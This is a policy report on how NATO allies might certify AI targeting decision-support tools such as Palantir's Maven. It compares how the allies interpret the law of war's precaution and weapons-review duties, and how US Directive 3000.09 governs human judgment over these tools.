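# Certifying AI-enabled military targeting tools across allies with differing human oversight requirements

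## What is an AI targeting tool, and what would allies certify?

An AI targeting tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to find, identify, rank or recommend targets for a human, who then decides whether to attack them. Officials and researchers also call it a decision-support system. Several members of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, now buy such software from the same American company. NATO also runs it at its headquarters, using intelligence that member states supply. But each state keeps its own rules on what a person must know or check before using force.

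Certification is an authority's formal statement that a particular version of a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Allies could save time and money by accepting a certification that another ally has already completed. No alliance-wide certificate for AI targeting tools appears to be in force, and it is unclear what one would have to cover, because people use "certified" for at least four different decisions.

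### One target, from first image to damage report

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff at several levels of command designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Staff can use decision-support software at any of these steps. In one hypothetical case, a rocket launcher sits under some trees, eighty metres from a farmhouse.

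The cycle begins with collection. A satellite photographs the area, a drone films it and a ground station intercepts a radio call. Sensors gather far more than analysts can look through by hand, and AI now does much of the sorting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, others that work on radar, audio or telephone calls, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that draft briefings. In the imaginary case, identification happens when an image model labels the shape under the trees as a launcher and other software connects it with the radio call.

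The launcher then goes onto a list as a target nomination, an unapproved proposal to attack a particular person or object. Software can compile and rank the list and summarize each entry. Staff officers and a legal adviser next ask whether the launcher is a lawful target, who is in the farmhouse and what a given warhead would do to the building. Software can also calculate the likely effects of particular weapons, a task called weaponeering. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, the coordinates pass to an aircraft or an artillery battery, which fires. Analysts then study new images to judge whether a second strike is needed, and an image model can make the first pass over those images.

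If the shape was really a piece of farm machinery, the wrong label would move it up the list, influence the choice of warhead and appear in the summary that the commander reads. No later step necessarily repeats the identification, so the number of human steps in the cycle is a poor guide to how many independent checks a target has passed.

Pressure to automate more of the cycle comes largely from the number of targets to be processed. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, recalls that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011, partly because it had few accredited targeting specialists and partly because of legal and policy friction between allies. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who advises the software company Oracle and so has a commercial interest in automation, wants more than ten times that capacity without more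 staff. Each specialist would then have less than a tenth of the time for each target, unless software did part of the work.

### Advice and autonomy

An AI targeting tool produces a list, map or recommendation that a person may or may not act on. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. International debate has focused on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this has drawn attention away from advisory software that may matter more in practice.

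Air-defence crews have used advisory software for decades to detect objects in the sky, and a simple program can work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such programs follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning tools instead derive their patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how a tool got from input to output. Inspectors can read through the rules of the older programs, but they have to rely much more on testing for machine-learning tools. Wood and colleagues warn that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and they want regulators to name the particular system they have in mind. This advice also suits certifiers, because an image classifier and a program that drafts summaries can fail in quite different ways.

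The line between advice and autonomy blurs in two places, one of which is the automation of steps after a human approves a target. *Special Report*, an article by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations in May 2026 with representatives of Palantir Technologies, which makes the best-known targeting platform. They said a military can automate parts of the platform to the point where, once a human approves a target, the software makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In one example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that a human remains in the loop but that the customer can choose how much to automate, within legal bounds. Palantir is describing its own product, but it has little reason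 to understate the human's role.

The tool can also influence the decision through the evidence it supplies. If it found the launcher, labelled it, ranked it, summarised it and suggested a weapon, the commander who presses "approve" may be seeing only information that came from the tool. The decision is still formally human, but the human may contribute little to it, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human role when it may diminish it.

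One product can range from giving advice to acting autonomously, depending on how its owner sets it up. Hart proposes an adjustable system that allows tight central control by humans in some conditions and complete autonomy in others. A certificate would therefore have to name the product's configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, data sources, settings and interface that the testers examined.

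### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the obvious candidate for a shared certificate. According to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Reuters report, the software analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and automatically marks possible targets such as military vehicles, installations and weapons stores, while soldiers approve the use of weapons. A memorandum of 9 March 2026 from the US deputy defence secretary made Maven a core military programme, according to Militarnyi's *US Selects Palantir's Maven AI System for Operations Planning*. The U.S. Marine Corps had already bought a licence covering all Marines, as it announced in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

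NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. The purchase took six months from requirement to contract. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists "intelligence fusion and targeting" among the system's functions, along with planning and faster decision-making. The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. Staff built more than 50 applications on it during 2025, according to a post by the programme's director, Colonel Arnel David, reported in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves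 full operating capability with NATO*. David later put the number of users above 10,000, in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Janes quoted a Vice Admiral Morley as saying that the software was already running at SHAPE, NATO's supreme military headquarters in Belgium, and at its joint force command in Brunssum, the Netherlands. When NATO announced the June milestone, it was still extending the system to all the headquarters below SHAPE.

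The national users are harder to count. A SHAPE representative said in 2025 that Maven was already active in nine NATO nations but did not name them (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). Poland is the clearest recent case, and *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) confirms the purchase. The Polish defence ministry signed the contract on 27 November 2026, and the users will include the General Staff, the special forces and the territorial defence force (Portal Obronny, *Umowa z Palantirem podpisana*). The minister put the price at about $300 million over five years (TVN24, *Umowa MON z Palantirem podpisana*).

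For other allies the public record establishes the supplier more firmly than the product:

- **United Kingdom.** The defence ministry signed a three-year agreement worth £240.6 million on 30 December 2025 for Palantir software that works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The contract notice, the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), does not mention Maven. An earlier partnership expressly covers targeting, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Asked in Parliament which projects involve Palantir, the defence minister Pollard (2026) answered that the ministry does not routinely publish such a list.
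- **Netherlands.** The government will keep its Palantir decision-support software until a European replacement is ready, which it expects in mid-2028, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). That letter does not name Maven either, but a member of parliament, Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, states that Dutch forces use Palantir within NATO, where Maven makes different countries' weapon systems work together.
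- **Denmark, Finland, Italy, Spain and Sweden.** Their defence authorities use Palantir software, though not all of them use Maven, according to Fakti's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*.
- **Germany and France.** Neither has adopted Maven for its own forces, and the head of Germany's cyber command objected in April 2026 to a private company's employees having access to a national military database, according to Fakti's *Palantir*.

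Officers in NATO posts may have to work with a targeting tool that their own government has never approved for national use. A French general at SHAPE received the letter confirming that NATO's Maven met its requirements, and a German officer commands the training centre that has built the software into NATO exercises.

### Four decisions behind one word

When an official describes a tool as approved or certified, the statement may refer to any of the following.

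| Decision | Question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Does the software meet its specification and work in its intended use? | Engineers and test officers |
| Legal review | Would this state's use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare be lawful? | The state's own legal reviewers |
| Permission to field | May forces install the software and connect it to their networks? | A ministry or headquarters, with its security authorities |
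| Permission to use in an operation | May this unit use it for this purpose in this campaign? | Commanders, within limits that governments set |

NATO's Maven has publicly passed part of this list. On 26 June 2026, NCIA told SHAPE by letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, which belongs under testing and evaluation. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network, which belongs under permission to field. Colonel David described the accreditation as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything", including missions, but it is a security decision. It does not establish how often an image model mistakes farm machinery for a launcher, it is not a legal review by any member state, and no commander could cite it as authority for a strike.

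There is also less published test evidence on targeting than the milestone might suggest. Maven went through several exercises, and the one NATO describes in most detail, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, tested how the software automated the scripting of the exercise and the moves of the opposing force. That test does not directly show whether the software identifies targets correctly. NATO may well have other results that it has not released.

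Poland's purchase of Maven shows how easily public discussion can confuse the categories. Defending the contract, the defence minister said that it complied with procurement law, that the state's legal office had assessed it favourably and that the security services, including military counter-intelligence, had checked the systems. All of this could be true even if nobody had asked whether a given use of Maven would comply with the law of war. The ministry also said that an authorised commander will always make the final decision, but this assurance does not specify what the commander must check first.

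"Verification" also has two meanings. To an engineer, it means checking that a system meets its specification. In the law of war, it is the attacker's duty to check that a proposed target may lawfully be attacked. A tool that passes every engineering check can still nominate a civilian farmhouse, while a careful commander can meet the legal duty even with mediocre software. From here on, this report uses "target verification" only for the legal duty and calls the engineering work "testing and evaluation."

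### Two allies and one launcher

Suppose two allies, A and B, share a headquarters and use the same tool in the same configuration. The tool nominates the launcher near the farmhouse based on the satellite image and the radio call. Under A's rules, a commander may approve the strike once an officer has looked at the image and a lawyer has agreed. B's rules also require someone to confirm the target from a second source, meaning information that the AI tool did not produce. B's officer asks a drone crew to look, but the nearest drone is forty minutes away, so B has to wait while A can strike now. If the drone's earlier video had already gone into the tool, B's officer would also have to decide whether that footage counts as a second source or as part of the first.

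A good test report on how reliably the tool recognises launchers is equally useful to both states. For A, a certificate may need to contain little else. B would also want to know whether the screen shows which sources went into a nomination, and whether an officer can approve one without the extra confirmation. If A's staff nominate the launcher and B's aircraft fly the mission, B has to find out whether anyone made a check that A's rules do not require.

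## What does the law of war require of the attacker and of the tool?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The sentence does not mention lawyers, drones or second sources. Allies A and B can therefore both apply it to the launcher near the farmhouse and disagree. A can conclude that an officer's look at the satellite image is enough, B can insist on a second source, and each can claim to be doing everything feasible.

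Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether the new weapons, means and methods of warfare they buy or adopt are lawful. A certificate for an AI targeting tool concerns what armed forces buy, but the commander who relies on it has to comply with Article 57, which governs attacks.

### The attacker's duties

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the attacker to check that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals enjoy, and that it is a military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An image model that labels an object as a rocket launcher provides much of the information needed for these checks. Labelling a building as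 a farmhouse provides far less, because a farmhouse becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as when enemy soldiers are using it, and a satellite image may not show that.

If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the treaty also requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have civilian uses. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it is a mistake to look for a single threshold of certainty, because such a threshold would not match how armed forces select targets or capture the balance the law is meant to strike. If they are right, a certifier cannot pick a confidence score of, say, 90% and declare every nomination above it verified.

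Even a verified target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Weaponeering software can estimate the damage to the farmhouse, but it has no legal threshold to apply, because the law does not specify how many civilian injuries would be excessive for destroying one launcher.

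Finally, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a commander approves the strike and a drone then films children walking into the yard. Somebody has to see the footage, understand that it matters and be able to contact the aircraft. A tool that removed a target from the screen as soon as a commander approved the strike would make this harder, even if it recognised launchers accurately.

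### What is feasible, and for whom?

Article 57 does not define "feasible". When they ratified the treaty, several states explained how they understood the word and what information their commanders should be judged on. Overheid.nl's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, from the Dutch government's treaty register, reproduces many of these declarations. They are interpretations by individual states, but they show what each government thought it was agreeing to.

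| State | Meaning of "feasible" | Information that counts | Doubt and cancelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Practicable or practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations | All information available to the person at the time, without hindsight | – |
| Canada | Same as Germany | Information reasonably available at the time | – |
| United Kingdom | Same as Germany | Information from all sources that is reasonably available at the time | The rule on doubt about persons applies only to substantial doubt. Only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel an attack have to do so |
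| Belgium | What is possible in the circumstances, for military as much as humanitarian reasons | Relevant information that is available and that it was feasible to obtain | – |
| Australia | – | Information from all sources that is available at the time | – |
| France | Similar to Germany | – | The rule on doubt about persons need not override the safety of troops. Cancelling requires only normal precautions, on the information available |

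These allies largely agree on what "feasible" means, and their definition makes the duty depend on the situation. Waiting forty minutes for a drone may not be practicable if the launcher is about to fire on a town, but it carries little risk if the crew is asleep and nothing suggests that the launcher will move. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study of the Danish armed forces' options, distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan and approve an attack in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which a target appears too late for that process. The same legal rules apply to both, but staff have much less time to gather or confirm information in dynamic targeting.

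B's second-source rule removes some of this flexibility. B may think a second source is nearly always feasible and therefore legally required, or it may have deliberately adopted a policy stricter than the treaty. The first would imply that A may be breaking the law, while the second would let A accommodate B without conceding a legal point.

Equipment also changes what is feasible. A unit with a drone overhead can check more than a unit with binoculars, and an AI tool that searches a week of video in seconds makes new checks possible. It also creates a problem that the drafters of the declarations are unlikely to have foreseen. The tool's database may contain yesterday's film of children outside the farmhouse when the commander's screen does not show it. Under the German wording, a lawyer could argue that the film was "available" to the commander. The British and Canadian wording gives the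 commander a better defence, since nobody could reasonably find one clip among thousands. Under the Belgian declaration, the dispute would be over whether searching for the film was feasible. No court appears to have decided such a case. This problem gives certifiers a reason to examine what the tool shows to each user, as well as what it detects.

International courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable person would have concluded with the same information, so a commander can be wrong without breaking the law. Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who devastated northern Norway during a retreat because he expected Soviet troops to follow him. They did not, but the judges held that the destruction was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgment of the facts as they appeared to him. In 2003, the Yugoslavia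 war crimes tribunal applied a similar test to proportionality in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The Galić test protects commanders who make honest mistakes, unless they ignored good reasons for doubt. According to Trabucco and Larsen, a commander who reasonably doubts a tool's reliability must stop using it, even if senior headquarters ordered its use. They also recommend that Danish commanders learn how developers trained and tested their tools and what the risks are.

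A certificate would therefore become part of what a reasonable commander is supposed to know. If the tool is certified to recognise launchers well in open country by day, the commander has a reason to rely on it there. If the certificate includes a warning that the tool confuses launchers under trees with farm machinery, a commander who approves our strike without a second look will have trouble calling the mistake reasonable. Trabucco and Larsen also expect that people will demand more certainty of commanders as the tools improve. That could make commanders too cautious or lead them to trust the tool too much.

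### Allies outside the treaty

Thirty of NATO's 32 members are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, and Turkey does not appear in Overheid.nl's register. Israel, which is outside NATO but a close military partner of several members, does not appear there either. Australia, Japan and South Korea are parties.

Customary law binds the states outside the treaty. It consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, notes in its online casebook that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in parallel with the Protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches the law of war, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of custom for the duty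 to take precautions. The study is not binding, and governments have disputed parts of it, but there is little to dispute on target verification. The US Department of Defense itself, when it announced a revision of its Law of War Manual in 2023, referred to an obligation to take feasible precautions to verify that potential targets are military objectives.

Doubt about civilian status has been more contentious. The first edition of the manual, in 2015, said customary law contains no presumption that a person or object is civilian, and the 2016 edition kept that position. One argument was that such a presumption would probably put civilians at greater risk. The department changed its position on 31 July 2023. According to the passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information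 available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders then exercise judgment in good faith.

Military lawyers disagreed about the new wording. One objected, in another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, that some doubt almost always remains in targeting and that the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. This objection has merit, but it applies almost equally to the treaty, which does not quantify doubt either. All the practitioners the lawyer had consulted disliked the change, but a third Lieber Institute post reports a wider range of opinion and suggests different wording for the rule.

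In practice the American wording may be no looser than that of some treaty parties. The United Kingdom limits the rule on persons to "substantial" doubt, and France does not let the rule override the safety of its own troops. An American commander who follows the manual must start from a presumption with no such exceptions on its face. But the manual is easier to change than a treaty. According to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the manual gives the department's personnel authoritative legal guidance, and its 2023 revision was the third since 2015. No later change to the passage on doubt appears to be public.

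Certifiers therefore need to know more than which allies have ratified the Protocol. If a tool marks an object "status uncertain", officers from two allies that have both ratified it might have different ideas of what to do next.

### Must a human do the verifying?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find that governments and scholars broadly accept that the law of war lets people rely on automated technology for parts of the judgments it requires. They also find wide acceptance that this reliance has limits and that humans remain legally responsible. Governments and scholars disagree about whether a person must judge that each particular target is lawful, or whether it is enough for people to set up a process that reliably gives the right answer.

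Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC and a number of experts warn that advisory tools may undermine people's ability to make the judgments the law requires, which depend on context and values. The wording of Article 57 gives some support to the ICRC's emphasis on human judgment, because it addresses people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Proportionality supports it further, because someone has to compare a military advantage with harm to civilians, and engineers have no correct answer against which to test a machine's comparison.

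The best reply is that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but not who must perform each check. A commander who relies on a radar operator or an intelligence analyst has not looked at everything in person, and nobody thinks this is unlawful. If software distinguishes launchers from tractors better than a tired analyst, requiring the analyst to do it could lead to civilian deaths. The duty to do "everything feasible" might even require the commander to use the software. This reply is persuasive for identifying objects but much weaker for proportionality, where the difficulty is weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage.

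The United States and the United Kingdom have emphasised what the law permits. In submissions to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, cited by Blanchard and Bruun, both governments said that people may use automated technology to support, inform and carry out parts of their legal judgments. American military planning is moving towards more automation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes new targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. According to the same doctrine, relying only on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, so the doctrine is better evidence of the Pentagon's aims than of its view of current law.

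Anyone who takes the permissive view still has to explain what makes relying on the tool reasonable. Blanchard and Bruun warn that officers who passively approve an advisory tool's recommendations can turn it into an autonomous weapon in practice. A government can answer that passive approval is a failure of training or staffing, not a reason to restrict the technology. That is a fair answer, but a government that gives it concedes that whether relying on the tool is lawful depends on the people and procedures around it.

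Some legal scholars go further than either government. They argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but not that a human carry it out, and that autonomous functions might one day perform it as well as people or better. On this view, compliance depends on the result, and human judgment has no special value if it produces more mistakes.

However, the same tool can be more reliable in one place than in another. Suppose that an image model recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of farm machines for launchers. In a rural district with 10 launchers and 2,000 farm machines, it would on average flag 9.5 launchers and 20 farm machines, so about two in three of the objects it flagged would be farm machines. At a military depot with 200 launchers and 200 farm machines, it would flag 190 launchers and 2 farm machines, so only about 1% would be farm machines. The software, test results and certificate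 would be the same at both sites, so nobody could tell from the test results alone whether a flagged object was more likely to be a launcher or a farm machine.

A defender of the result-based view can accept all this and propose that the tool estimate its error rate for each district. But the tool would need estimates of roughly how many launchers and farm machines were there, and of whether the enemy had started disguising one as the other. Somebody has to decide whether those estimates are good enough to rely on the tool for lethal strikes on this kind of target in this district. That makes it hard to remove human judgment altogether, though it does not prove that a human must confirm each target.

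The law now probably requires at least that people make that decision and have a real chance to notice and act on contrary evidence. Whether a person must also confirm each target is unsettled. If the result-based view is right, allies could cover most of target verification by sharing good test reports. If the ICRC's view is right, a certifier must also examine how much time people have, what they see and whether they can disagree with the machine's output.

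### Does an advisory tool need a legal review?

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state has to determine whether the treaty, or any other international law that applies to it, would prohibit the item's use in some or all circumstances. The article lays down no procedure, but reviews generally follow these steps:

1. **Decide whether the duty applies.** Reviewers ask whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new to this state. A substantial modification can make an old item new again.
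2. **Describe the item and its normal or expected use.** This takes technical data and test results as well as the planned instructions for users.
3. **Look for specific bans.** Reviewers check the treaties that the state has joined, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
4. **Apply the general rules.** They ask whether the item would cause unnecessary suffering, whether forces can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe damage to the environment.
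5. **Reach a finding.** The state approves the item, approves it with conditions or rejects it.

These steps suit a new shell better than new software. No treaty bans advisory targeting tools, and software that recommends targets does not wound anybody by itself. The useful part of reviewing an AI tool is describing its expected use and assessing whether forces that use it as intended can still distinguish soldiers from civilians. Reviewers will probably approve the tool with conditions, such as limits on target types or a requirement that somebody look at the original image.

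There is no agreement on whether a state has to go through these steps for an advisory tool. The ICRC thinks it often does. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it regards tools built into weapon platforms as "means" of warfare and tools that influence how forces use weapons as "methods". The argument is appealing because staff who used to find targets by studying photographs and now work through a machine's ranked list have changed how they fight, even if they use the same missile.

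Trabucco and Larsen discuss four tests that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has proposed for deciding which tools need a review. She asks whether the tool could make it harder for a state to comply with the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it provides actionable intelligence instead of merely presenting information, and whether its users intend it to contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm on the battlefield. The tool in the launcher case meets all four, since it labels the target, ranks it and suggests a warhead.

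Three of the four tests also cover maps, which states do not normally put through an Article 36 review. Armies cannot plan attacks without maps, they use them to direct fire, and bad maps can lead to unlawful strikes. Faulty maps contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Only the test of actionable intelligence excludes maps, and it is the hardest to apply. A list of vehicles ranked by priority, for example, both presents information and steers staff towards the top of the list. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these tools exist to filter a complicated battlefield and highlight what seems relevant.

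Opponents of compulsory review can argue from the text that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare, not everything that informs a commander. If it covered every influence on a decision, it would cover radios, weather forecasts and perhaps staff training, and reviewers would have less time for weapons. Trabucco and Larsen add that armed forces already put new systems through demanding procurement procedures, with extensive testing and evaluation, and that these could address many of Klonowska's concerns.

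However, procurement staff may test against a specification that does not mention the law, and outsiders cannot assume that the tests took place. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers and armed forces have frequently sidelined or cut short rigorous testing to field AI quickly. Trabucco and Larsen accept that a tool without a formal weapons review may receive less legal scrutiny, and they suggest adding a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. Both camps therefore want much the same kind of review, but they disagree on whether Article 36 already requires it.

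The case for review is strong when a tool proposes individual targets or suggests weapons, and stronger when its owner connects it to a weapon. It would be odd to review a missile but ignore the software that aims it, as in Palantir's Link 16 example, where the software sent an approved target straight to an aircraft's computer. The case is weaker for a program that only summarises reports. States have not yet addressed the question systematically, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, so two allies could both act in good faith while only one reviewed the tool.

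Assaad and Dorsey argue that the duty to review new weapons is customary law and therefore also binds states outside the treaty, though they call this only arguable. The United States, which is one of those states, reviews its weapons under its own policies either way. An American review might be as thorough as a German one, but Germany could not assume that the American review addressed the same legal questions.

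### Why a lawful tool can still produce an unlawful attack

Article 36 reviewers assess a tool's normal or expected use before it reaches the battlefield. They cannot know who will be in the farmhouse on a particular evening, whether the launcher will be about to fire or whether a smaller warhead will be available. Compliance with Article 57 depends on such facts, so a finding that forces can use the tool lawfully does not mean that every use will be lawful. An attack may also be lawful even though nobody reviewed the tool, for example if B's officer confirms the launcher independently, checks the farmhouse and chooses a small warhead.

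Assaad and Dorsey apply this reasoning to two Israeli systems in the Gaza war, Gospel, which recommends buildings and other fixed targets, and Lavender, which focuses on individuals. They conclude that both could in principle pass an Article 36 review. They object mainly to how Israeli forces used the tools, especially the speed and volume of targeting. According to Trabucco and Larsen, Gospel can generate 200 targets in 10 days, whereas 25 to 30 human analysts would need about 200 days. A reviewer who examined recommendations one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss the danger that people approving twenty a day would stop looking carefully.

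Under the Israeli procedure that Trabucco and Larsen describe, a high-ranking officer approves fixed targets and the chief of staff or his deputy approves individuals. A commander could not escape blame by saying that Gospel had recommended the target. But these approvals do not show whether any particular strike was lawful, and most of the evidence that would show this is secret.

A tool or its use can also change after review. Maven began as a project to analyse video, but operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey use it as an example of "intention creep", in which forces gradually come to use a system for a purpose that its reviewers did not consider. They think such a change calls for a new review, and that a change in a machine-learning model's behaviour after deployment may call for one too. If A reviewed a program for finding vehicles in video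 and B now uses it to rank people for attack, A's approval is of little use to B.

Even after an attack, it may take a long time to determine whether it was lawful. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after attacks that kill civilians. The legal tests take time to apply because investigators have to reconstruct what the commander knew, what else the commander could feasibly have learned and how much advantage the attack promised at the time. Records from an AI tool could help if the tool preserved what was on the screen. Investigators could also learn from the tool's certificate how well it usually performed, which is relevant to whether the commander acted reasonably, but not what happened in the attack under investigation.

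### Reviews that allies cannot read

No official register lists the states that conduct Article 36 reviews. Published estimates, some several years old, have generally put the number of states with a known standing procedure at about twenty or fewer of the treaty's more than 170 parties. The real number may be higher, because a state can review its weapons without announcing it, and Article 36 does not require it to publish or share the result.

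Even governments that are open about their procedures seldom release their findings. The UK government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* covers whether and when the government reviews new weapons, and how states exchange good practice. It can help another ally build a review office, but it does not include British lawyers' conclusions about particular products. The United States has published a few reviews of conventional arms, including one of combat shotguns in 1997. No state appears to have published a review of an AI targeting tool.

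There are understandable reasons to withhold a review. A good one would describe the conditions in which the tool fails, which would be useful to an enemy, and it might include the supplier's trade secrets or privileged legal advice. But an ally that can't read the review can learn only that it took place.

Even a shared review would need some adjustment for each ally, because Article 36 directs each state to apply the law that binds it, and allies have joined different treaties. The United States has not banned cluster munitions, so a weaponeering program could lawfully recommend them to American forces. Germany and the United Kingdom have joined the treaty that bans them, so their forces could not lawfully follow the same recommendation, even if the software had worked exactly as its American reviewers expected.

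The conditions attached to an approval matter for the same reason. Suppose A's lawyers approved the targeting tool on the assumption that an officer would always open the original satellite image before passing on a nomination. If A tells B only that its lawyers approved the tool, B's staff may rely on the summary screen without knowing that the approval depended on an officer opening the image.

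## What does the United States require of humans who use AI in targeting?

No American statute appears to require an officer to open the original image, or make any other particular check, before approving a target that an AI tool has nominated. American commanders must follow the law of war, which includes a duty to take feasible precautions. The more specific rules are Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, and the department can change them without a vote in Congress. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would make human judgment in targeting a statutory duty, but none had become law by 5 December 2026.

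Congress has so far legislated more about the software than about the person using it. The enacted defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. That provision helps with testing and evaluation but does not require human oversight.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires reviews to check that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never been clearly defined, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. American diplomats told United Nations talks in 2018 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level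 of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. They also said that human judgment need not mean manual control. According to The Straits Times, the wording falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

Flexible wording is hard to certify against. Suppose an officer looks at the launcher nomination for five seconds and presses "approve". The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't list what the officer must check, so a tester who timed the review still wouldn't know whether the tool had passed.

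The directive distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator still selects which ones to engage.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon can stay within limits of time and area, and that there are plans for testing. Before forces receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman check the test results and the legal review. Semi-autonomous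 weapons and some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from both approvals.

Most AI targeting tools fall outside this procedure. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which would seem to exclude software that shows a ranked list on a headquarters screen. If the same software sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as in Palantir's Link 16 example, a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. But it still would not need the senior reviews, because a human had selected the target. An ally therefore cannot assume that senior American officials examined Maven under the directive, though Maven may well have gone through other testing and legal checks.

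### A revision that is three months late

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by 5 December, so the 2023 directive is presumably still in force, though the department could have issued a new one without announcing it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the committees need not tell the public.

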